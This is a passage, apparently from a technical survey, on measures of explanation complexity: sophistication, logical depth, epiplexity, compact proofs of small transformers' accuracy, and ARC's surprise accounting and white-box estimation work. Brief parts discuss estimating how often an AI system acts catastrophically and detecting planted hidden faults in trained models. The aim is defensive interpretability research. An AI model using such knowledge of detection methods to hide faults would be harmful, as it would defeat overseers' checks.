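This also happens outside the small language. In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) prove that for infinitely many strings, raising the tolerance from c to c plus a multiple of log c cuts sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. One remedy is to add the tolerance to the sophistication and minimise the sum, c + soph_c(x), over all c. For the example, the minimum is 9, from a tolerance of 8 and a set described in 1 bit. But if each bit of tolerance counted as two bits instead of one, the minimum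 would be 13, with no tolerance and a completely different set. The result therefore depends on how tolerance is weighted, an objection that Antunes and colleagues acknowledge.

The kind of model allowed in the first part matters less, with one exception. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* shows that finite sets, computable probability models and functions that always give an answer all give the same amount of meaningful information, up to a logarithmic term. But if the first part can be a universal computer, every regularity can move into the second part as a program, and the sophistication of every object falls to zero.

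Sophistication is hard to use even with a settled tolerance. Estimating it requires two linked searches, one for the set and one for the best way to pick out x from it, whereas bounding K requires only one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add that any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which no proof can establish the sophistication of any particular string. The regularities that sophistication counts may also differ from those a person would pick. *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012) gives the example of a three-legged horse, whose best two-part description might well put the three legs in the general part, although people think of horses as having four.

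Aaronson and colleagues consider the worst problem with sophistication to be that it is low for the half-mixed coffee. A short program with some randomness can simulate the mixing, and its output is almost always a typical member of a simple set, the outputs with about the same probability. The tendrils look complicated only to someone who can't run the simulation. Aaronson and colleagues suggest limiting the programs' computing resources, which would block this argument.

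### Perfect chess in a few lines

A program can play perfect chess by trying every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) pointed out that a perfect solution exists in theory but can't be computed in practice. Hsu (2013) gives the figures in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. There are about 1,000 possibilities for a move by White and a reply by Black, and a typical game lasts 40 such pairs, which makes 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon estimated that a program checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though dividing the figures gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

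The alternative is to store the best move for every position. There are roughly 10⁴³ positions, with about 32 legal moves in each, so an entry takes 5 bits and the whole table takes about 5 × 10⁴³ bits. Looking up a move would be quick, but the table is too large for anyone to build.

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }.

*Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates counting running time by noting that a very short program is not very practical if it runs for a million years before answering. Levin defined Kt for strings, and *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the search method behind it to policies. For chess, let running time be the number of steps needed to choose the first move, counting each variation as one step. Suppose the search program is 10,000 bits long and looking up a move takes 1,000 steps.

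| | Exhaustive search | Stored table |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁴³ |
| Steps for the first move | 10¹²⁰ | 1,000 |
| log₂ of the steps | 399 | 10 |
| Length plus log₂ of the steps | 10,399 | about 5 × 10⁴³ |

The search program still scores far better than the table, because its impractically long running time adds only 4 percent to its score. For the table to score better, the logarithm of running time would need a weight of about 10⁴¹ instead of 1.

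The logarithm makes sense for Levin's problem of finding a program without knowing anything about it. Hutter explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that Levin's search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length l a share 2⁻ˡ of the time. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes after about t × 2ˡ steps, and the logarithm of that number is l + log₂ t. One more bit of length adds as much to this sum as doubling the running time. Including running time also makes Kt computable, unlike K. But someone who receives an explanation only has to use it, not find it by blind search, and for them 10¹²⁰ steps are far worse than a few hundred extra bits.

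The term for running time can be no larger than the difference made by the choice of language. A run of 10¹²⁰ steps adds 399 bits, which is about the difference that Kolmogorov expected between two reasonable languages. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) similarly objects that the unspecified constant is too large for anyone to observe the difference between K and Kt on the time scale of the universe.

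Charles Bennett's logical depth keeps time separate instead of adding it to length. In the simpler version that Antunes and colleagues use, it is the running time of the fastest program whose length is within c bits of the shortest:

depth_c(x) = min { time(p) : |p| ≤ K(x) + c and U(p) = x }.

Random tables are shallow because the shortest program for one contains the table itself, and trivial tables are shallow too. Perfect chess is probably very deep. The search program limits its depth to at most about 10¹²⁰ steps per move, and a slightly longer program that remembers each position it has evaluated could lower that limit towards 10⁴³. The stored table counts only if the tolerance c is about 5 × 10⁴³, and the depth then falls to the time for a lookup. For any reasonable tolerance, therefore, logical depth measures the work that a short description of chess leaves to its user.

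Logical depth is a less reliable guide to how complicated something looks. Aaronson and colleagues point out that short, fast programs can produce intricate patterns, as Conway's Game of Life does by applying a simple rule to a grid of cells. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) notes that changing the universal machine can multiply logical depth, but changes Kolmogorov complexity only by an added constant.

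Depth and sophistication are defined differently but are closely related. Antunes and colleagues measure a running time in bits, as the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting. On this scale the two measures agree up to logarithmic terms. A simple loop can count past 10¹²⁰, so perfect chess has little depth in bits despite its great depth in steps. This is consistent with its low sophistication.

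*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) describes another measure, called computational depth. One version is K under a time limit minus ordinary K, which is the number of extra bits an observer needs because of the limit. The shortest perfect chess program that takes at most a billion steps per move has between about 10,000 and 5 × 10⁴³ bits, but nobody knows its exact length or can say which end of the range it is nearer.

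The condition for an adequate explanation should therefore include a time limit T for each answer:

L_min(f, D, ε, T) ≤ R.

No known description of perfect chess meets this condition for a human reader. Descriptions that allow some error can meet it. For example, the rules of thumb in chess books require only moderate amounts of calculation and memory. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, called this middle range the "human window".

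### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the observer's limits into the definition of information. Let V be the family of prediction rules that an observer can use. A rule's surprise at an outcome is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that outcome. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can reach when predicting Y with no other information, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest when the rule can also use X. The usable information that X provides about Y is

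I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's measure of information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. If V is a smaller family of functions, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted text keeps its Shannon information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but ordinary readers can't use it until someone decrypts it.

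Parity shows how much usable information depends on V. Let X be ten random bits and Y their parity. If each rule in V can read only nine of the bits, none can predict Y better than chance, so X provides no usable information about Y. If V contains a rule that checks whether the number of 1s in all ten bits is odd or even, X provides one bit of usable information, the maximum possible for Y.

The same formula can score an explanation by how much it reduces the surprise of an observer who already has the input. In chess, the position alone determines the best move, given a fixed rule for ties, so no explanation can add anything for an unlimited observer who knows the rules. For a club player, a good rule of thumb adds some usable information, but the text of the search program adds practically none. This score is close to simulatability, provided that V matches what readers can do. Xu and colleagues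 tested the measure on other problems and found it more effective than Shannon's for working out how variables depend on each other and for learning fair representations of data.

Usable information measures the improvement in prediction but not the length of the rule that achieves it. Finzi and colleagues also object that V limits the time needed to use a rule but not the time needed to find it.

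### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of the structure itself, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It applies MDL with a time limit. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to data X, and produce samples like it, within time T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over possible data. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The average surprise that remains, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy.

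The effect of the time limit is clearest for pseudorandom numbers. Suppose a secure generator stretches a secret key of 256 random bits into a million bits. The K of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, but no feasible computation can tell the output from coin tosses without the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to feasible computation, such output has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, so these observers can learn almost nothing from it.

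Epiplexity needs no tolerance, because it uses the program with the lowest total. It can still be unstable, because if two programs have nearly the same total but very different lengths, a small change in the data or the time limit can change which one is used.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the network's prediction loss on each new piece of data exceeds its loss at the end of training. If the loss averages 5.5 bits per token over a million tokens and ends at 5 bits, the estimate is 500,000 bits of structure. A stricter method has a network learn from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to transmit the trained network this way. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

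Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits identify any of them. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, they soon predicted almost perfectly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was near zero. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three generating programs are almost identical in length, but these models learned very different amounts from their output.

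A second experiment with rule 54 compared models that predicted the final state in one go with models that could work through the intermediate steps. With little computation, the one-go models did better, and their epiplexity rose as their compute budget grew, probably because they learned more about the moving shapes that the rule produces and how they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. An observer without enough time to do that needs a longer description, made up of shortcuts.

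A reader with less time may therefore need a longer explanation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, shows the same trade-off between length and time. Its learning algorithm and the rules of chess are short, and together they determine the trained network apart from random choices. The network's weights take up megabytes, and training them took thousands of hours on specialised chips. Instructions to repeat the training are a short description of the network, but they don't help someone who wants to know why it sacrificed a bishop.

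High epiplexity also seems to go with learning things that are useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either after the moves, as usual, or before them. Epiplexity was higher when the position came first, because the models had to work out how the game had reached it. After further training, these models were more accurate at judging which side was ahead than models trained on the usual order, and about equally good at solving chess puzzles. Among the datasets compared, web text had the most epiplexity and small images the least. Over 99 percent of the information in the images counted as random.

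### Whose limits to use

Gauderis and colleagues argue that standard measures of an explanation's complexity describe human readers badly because they assume unlimited computing power. They briefly suggest epiplexity as a possible improvement for future work to explore, but did not test it. The chess example supports their criticism, since the search program is a good explanation only for someone who can run it.

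Epiplexity may not describe human readers well. Finzi and colleagues measured it for neural networks, and their comparison of datasets used a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which would take a person about 190 billion years at one operation per second. Low epiplexity can also mean either that the data are simple, as with rule 15, or that the observer can't find any structure in them, as with rule 30. Someone who used low epiplexity to look for easily explained models could therefore choose ones that are impossible to explain.

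The choice of observer raises the same difficulty as the choice of language. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that the result depends on the learner's computing budget and built-in biases. It also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated data, but the data's epiplexity can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code.

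As with a language, the remedy is to fix the observer in advance and check the choice against real readers. Finzi and colleagues allow for limits on memory or on the kinds of program available as well as on time, so the definition could in principle accommodate a particular group of people, though someone would still have to find out what that group's limits are. Using epiplexity as a target when training models to be explainable would be harder still, because existing estimates are too slow to guide each training step, according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026).

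A time limit also leaves out part of what makes an explanation hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of describing a model's parts and their connections from the difficulty of relating those parts to ideas the reader already has. A reader may have enough time to work through a ten-line program and still not know what its variables stand for.

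## Proof length and surprise accounting

Someone who understands how a program works can often show that it gives the right answers without trying every input. We can therefore also measure an explanation by how much checking it saves. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and compared proofs that used more or less knowledge of how the network works.

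The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models. Each has a single layer with one attention head, the part that selects which positions in the input to draw on. Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and on average these were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

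All 151 models work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold for every increase of 1 in the number, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The head then copies that number to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of inputs.

### Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

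Each proof combines a calculation on one network's weights with a theorem that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They wrote 102 proof strategies, of which 100 are variants of the shortest kind.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof, which needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, relies on the network's calculation splitting into three paths. One determines where the network attends, one copies, and one passes the last number straight to the output. Because of the way these paths combine, the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, made up of the original input's largest number, its last number and at most one other.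 The proof therefore only has to check inputs with three or fewer distinct numbers.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid going through even these. Because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, the proofs can put all sufficiently small numbers into one group and assume the worst case for the whole group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
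| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The reduction in operations grows with the length of the input. For networks that take twenty numbers as input, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88 percent in under two minutes.

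This trade-off resembles an error-length curve, with the gap between guaranteed and true accuracy in place of the error. But length here means running time rather than number of bits. Like the program for perfect chess, the instruction "run the network on every input" is very short but takes a lot of computation to carry out, and proof length counts that computation.

The last column of the table gives each proof's unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free values needed to describe the network's behaviour fully once we accept the structure that the proof assumes. Gross and colleagues calculate it by taking each part that the proof treats as a black box, multiplying its number of possible inputs by the number of values it outputs, and adding up the results. Brute force treats the whole network as one black box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 output scores, which gives 2³⁰. The cubic proof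 mainly leaves three tables of 64 by 64 values unexplained, which gives roughly 2¹⁴.

Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that short proofs require understanding. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because a proof has to work through whatever it treats as a black box. Better evidence comes from two versions of the sub-cubic proof that have about the same length. One guarantees 70 percent accuracy by using the fact that some parts of the network barely vary with certain inputs, while the other ignores this and guarantees only 35 percent.

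### Why worst-case noise ruins short proofs

Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues explain that these proofs also compress the network more, and so lose more detail. But among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful description led to a stronger guarantee. For example, some proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. At the same proof length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks with a higher ratio.

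Removing the strongest patterns leaves a small remainder that looks like noise, but a proof still has to account for it. Unless the proof shows how the leftover values combine, it has to allow for the most harmful combination. Suppose that 100 leftover values are each +1 or −1. If the signs are random, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but in the worst case it is 100. Over three such stages in a row, this tenfold gap can become a thousandfold one.

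This happened in the networks that find the largest number. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix by its strongest pattern and bounding the remainders separately. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying out the matrices would have solved the problem, but the approximation was meant to avoid that work.

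Some researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise fails to build up from layer to layer. If so, a deep network may have no short proof of its accuracy even when a short, correct account of how it works exists. Proof length would then overstate how complicated the network is, because most of the proof would be about noise.

### Explanations that presume no hidden structure

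The Alignment Research Center (ARC) helped to fund this research, but concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using heuristic explanations instead. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and makes a best guess on that basis. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are 0, but this is the natural estimate for anyone who knows of no pattern in them.

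For the networks that find the largest number, a heuristic explanation estimates the effect of the noise instead of assuming the worst case. Its accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were. But they are not guarantees, and they may need revising if someone finds a pattern that the explanation missed.

Without a proof, we need another way to tell a good explanation from a poor one. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a fact about the network still is to someone who has the explanation:

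total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term in surprise accounting counts the coincidences the explanation relies on. A coincidence that had an even chance of not happening adds one bit. The second term is −log₂ of the probability that the explanation gives to the fact being explained. The sum has the same form as in minimum description length (MDL), but the first term measures how unlikely the explanation was to work out, not how long it takes to write down.

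### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half uses seven gates to combine the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value is left. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and some connections contain a NOT, which reverses the value. The bottom half has the same shape and reads the same eight inputs. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The gates and NOTs look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

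With no explanation, each output has 1 bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin toss. The total is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs, or **256 bits**.

The first explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying this takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each of the 256 outputs now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise. The total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

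The next explanation adds the pattern of NOTs. The two halves have 15 pairs of matching connections. In each of the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT, so the two halves start from opposite values. In each of the other seven, either both connections have a NOT or neither does. Checking this pattern takes 15 bits.

Suppose the halves start from opposite values. At the first pair of matching gates, the outputs are also opposite if one gate is an AND and the other an OR. If both gates are the same kind, their outputs agree exactly half of the time. When the kinds of gate are random, the correlation between the halves is therefore −1 at the inputs, −0.5 after one layer, −0.25 after two and −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The total is 16 + 91.17 = **107.17 bits**, so adding 15 bits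 of explanation reduced the remaining surprise by only slightly more than 15 bits.

The final explanation includes the fact that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, which relate AND to OR through NOT, the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 + 0 = **23 bits**.

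A partial explanation can be almost worthless until someone finds the last piece. In the example, a researcher who stopped after finding the pattern of NOTs would have seen practically no benefit, although the pattern made the 23-bit explanation possible.

### When to stop looking

ARC's criterion for stopping is that an explanation gives full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network or circuit. Picking the best of 2ⁿ random candidates counts as n bits. The circuit's builder chose its top half at random, then copied it with every choice reversed and joined the halves with an OR. That fixed the same 23 two-way choices that the explanation lists.

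By this criterion, a lookup table is sometimes a complete explanation. Suppose someone trains a network to memorise 1,000 labels chosen by coin toss. A random set of answers has only about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching them all, so finding the network takes about 1,000 bits of optimisation, and a table of the labels also takes 1,000 bits. ARC says a table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. But if a network has learned a short method for computing the parity of ten bits, a table of its answers would no longer be enough, because an account of the method could take far fewer bits.

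The criterion therefore doesn't require an explanation to be short in absolute terms. If training put a billion bits of optimisation into a model, an explanation with a billion bits of surprise would count as full understanding.

### Ten, 32 and 432 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied the criterion to trained networks from *AlgZoo*, its collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has done the most work on the networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

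The smallest of these reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to pick the smaller. It has ten weights and is wrong on about one pair in 13,000. The difference between its two output scores is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. The network is right when Δ is positive for x₀ > x₁ and negative for x₁ > x₀. In four of the regions, this only requires the right coefficient to be the larger one. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients must be almost equal. They are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, which leaves a thin wedge of wrong answers and accounts for the observed error rate.

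| What the explanation checks | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise left once the explanation is given | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers this a full understanding, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. The same method won't work for much deeper networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain. Training can't have put more bits of optimisation into the weights than they can hold, so that explanation would fail the criterion.

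The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to avoid checking every region. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they are about the smallest one.

They failed with a network that reads ten numbers, has 432 weights and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Several of its 16 hidden units have clear roles. One holds the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent number. Others calculate the largest number with a different recent one left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99 percent of the time.

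But most of the trained network's units don't correspond to units in the handmade one. The researchers could account for five of the 16 units, but most of the other 11 have many more connections. They also didn't work out how the errors in their approximations add up, so they couldn't derive the network's accuracy from its weights. They found a good way to do the task but didn't establish that the network does it that way, so their account lacks mechanistic faithfulness.

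Volunteers later described more of the network. One closely fitted the activity of four units using the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another traced how the network's internal state spirals as it reads the list, with the angle encoding the position of the answer. These descriptions came largely from watching the network run, but ARC's standard requires an estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights.

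### Competing with random sampling

By then, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had turned to a different measure. *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough. The obvious method to compare against is random sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. An explanation is useful if it leads to a more accurate estimate than sampling does with the same amount of computation.

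This measure also suits ARC's main purpose of estimating how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the combined probability. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs.

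ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a suitable explanation always allows an estimate at least as good as sampling. Let M be a network design with weights θ. The principle states that there is an estimation procedure G for that design and, for every θ, an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

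Here x is a random input, c is a randomly chosen question about the network, and G may take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. The question is random because π could otherwise just contain the answer. G must also be "mechanistic", meaning it works from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples, though ARC has no formal definition of this term.

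Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, although its gates would lead us to expect 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. The cause might be that only the first ten input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Such an explanation would then identify the ten bits that matter, and G would check the combinations. As with sophistication, the explanation contains only the structure and leaves the accidental details to calculation.

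ARC generally considers matching sampling easier than full understanding. Matching sampling is still hard, and the researchers would regard doing so on the 432-weight network as a major breakthrough.

### Results on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the most progress on networks with random weights, which need no explanation π because training has not yet put any structure into them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which ARC published in May 2026, addresses how to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, on random inputs.

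The method starts from the means, variances and higher-order correlations of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. For layers of n units, it reaches a given error about n times faster than sampling when n is large enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were more accurate than sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. They also did well on rare events, and sometimes estimated a probability to within 30 percent when it was 100 times too small for sampling to measure with similar compute.

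Deeper networks are harder for the method, and it doesn't yet work on trained networks. Training can make a few particular higher-order correlations important, and an explanation would have to specify which ones to track. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but these didn't involve trained weights either.

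The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a public competition to speed up progress, opening with a warm-up round on 28 May 2026. Entrants had to estimate the average activity of units in random MLPs within a fixed number of operations, using any method. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

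The networks in the first main phase had 32 layers of 256 units, four times as many layers as in the warm-up, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

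The leading entries did not simply sample inputs at random. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of inputs spread very evenly over all directions, and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on the public test networks. Another entry, *predicting a network without running* (jamesrahenry), compared formulas with sampling across many network shapes. The two methods performed almost equally well at the shape used in the first phase. Sampling overtook the formulas at about 24 layers for networks 64 units wide, but only beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 units wide.

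These results show that the known mechanistic methods lose their advantage as depth grows, even in untrained networks. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough estimator exists.

ARC had conjectured a stronger version of the principle, in which some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor, but this is false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The speed-up does exist in several cases, including random logical formulas. The original principle, which only requires the estimator to match sampling, remains open.

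### Who decides what counts as a free choice

Surprise accounting counts every choice that could have gone another way as surprise, so someone has to decide which choices those are. ARC's two main examples differ here. For the ten-weight network, the researchers first rewrote the network in an equivalent standard form, and counted no surprise for this step because it is possible whatever the weights are. For the circuit, they counted the exact arrangement of the gates as surprise.

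De Morgan's laws let us turn any AND gate in the circuit into an OR gate, or the reverse, without changing what the circuit computes. We add a NOT to each of the gate's inputs and to its output, or remove the one already there. We can therefore rewrite the bottom half so that each gate is the opposite kind to its partner in the top half. This is always possible, so it adds no bits under the rule used for the ten-weight network. We then only need to check the 15 pairs of connections and the final OR, so the full explanation takes 16 bits instead of 23.

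The 7-bit difference arises because 128 arrangements of the bottom half compute the same function, and the 23-bit count includes the 7 bits needed to specify one of them. ARC allowed that its construction might be accidentally redundant, and these equivalent arrangements show that it is. The redundancy also makes the amount of optimisation ambiguous, because the builder fixed 23 choices but 16 bits of selection would have been enough to produce a circuit of this kind.

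The probabilities similarly depend on an assumption about what chance would produce. The 22 bits for nearly equal coefficients in the ten-weight network depend on the assumption that their relative difference was equally likely to take any value in a broad range. If random networks of this kind often have similar coefficients, the coincidence is less surprising and counts for fewer bits. This assumption has the same role as the choice of language in Kolmogorov complexity, so it should also be fixed before anyone compares explanations.

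### Estimating the optimisation

The criterion for full understanding also requires knowing the number of bits of optimisation, which nobody can read off a trained network. The size of the weights gives only a loose upper limit. Ten weights stored at 32 bits each take 320 bits, eight times the 40 bits of surprise in ARC's account. An account with 300 bits of surprise would also be below this limit, though it would clearly miss something. ARC bases its judgement that 40 bits is about right on an argument about what training had to achieve, not on a measurement.

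For very small networks, one could in principle measure the bits of optimisation by drawing weights at random and counting how many of the resulting networks are as accurate as the trained one. If about one in 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) is, the trained network took about 40 bits of optimisation. This might be feasible for ten weights, but if a network took several hundred bits, random sampling would never produce a match.

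ARC's longer-term plan is to build the explanation during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a procedure that ARC hopes will detect structure as training adds it to the model and pass it to the estimator as advice. A record of what training changed could also help with structure that is hard to find afterwards, such as a hidden fault that someone has planted. ARC aims for a procedure that takes no longer than training, so training and explaining a model would together take at most about twice as long as training alone.

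### Whether anyone needs to read it

ARC wants a complete explanation of a network that an algorithm can use, whereas most research in this area aims at a partial understanding that people can follow. ARC's explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. One suggestion is that it could be a compressed form of the weights. Researchers working on parameter decomposition also look for a simpler description of the weights, but they try to divide the weights into parts that people can study.

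Bits of surprise are a poor guide to how hard an explanation is to follow, even when the totals are small. The 23-bit explanation of the circuit fits in one sentence for someone who knows De Morgan's laws: the bottom half is the opposite of the top half, and the final gate is an OR. The explanation of the ten-weight network needs less than twice as many bits, but it takes a page of algebra and a diagram of six regions. A table of 1,000 random labels needs 1,000 bits, but someone can learn to use it in seconds.

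The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants people to understand the estimation methods themselves. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) reserve one set of contest prizes for the methods that most improve understanding. ARC is less interested in opaque code optimised by language models, but accepts code written by such models "providing it can be deciphered". If experts understood an estimator, an auditor could rely on its estimate of how often a lender's network makes a certain kind of mistake, even if nobody had read the explanation the estimator used. But a refused applicant could not learn from that estimate why the network turned them down.

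## Description length inside trained networks

An explanation for human readers has to come in pieces small enough to study. Trained networks have no obvious pieces, so researchers must choose how to divide them, and that choice largely determines the explanation's length. They can divide the network's activity on each input, its weights, or the connections that perform a particular task.

### What a dictionary costs

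The figure of 1,405 bits per token for GPT-2 that Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated comes from treating a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a way of sending a network's activity to a friend. If L₀ items are active out of a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

L₀(B + log₂ D) bits.

Researchers usually train SAEs to reproduce a network's activity accurately with as few active items as possible. This favours ever larger dictionaries, because a larger dictionary can have a separate item for every combination of smaller items. At the extreme, the dictionary has a separate item for every pattern of activity. The SAE then achieves the best possible sparsity, with only one active item at a time, but it only lists what the network did.

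Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that counting bits rules out this extreme. They consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, and give its description length as 13,993 bits per token. That figure is the product of the two bracketed terms in their formula, but the formula adds them. The sum is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405.

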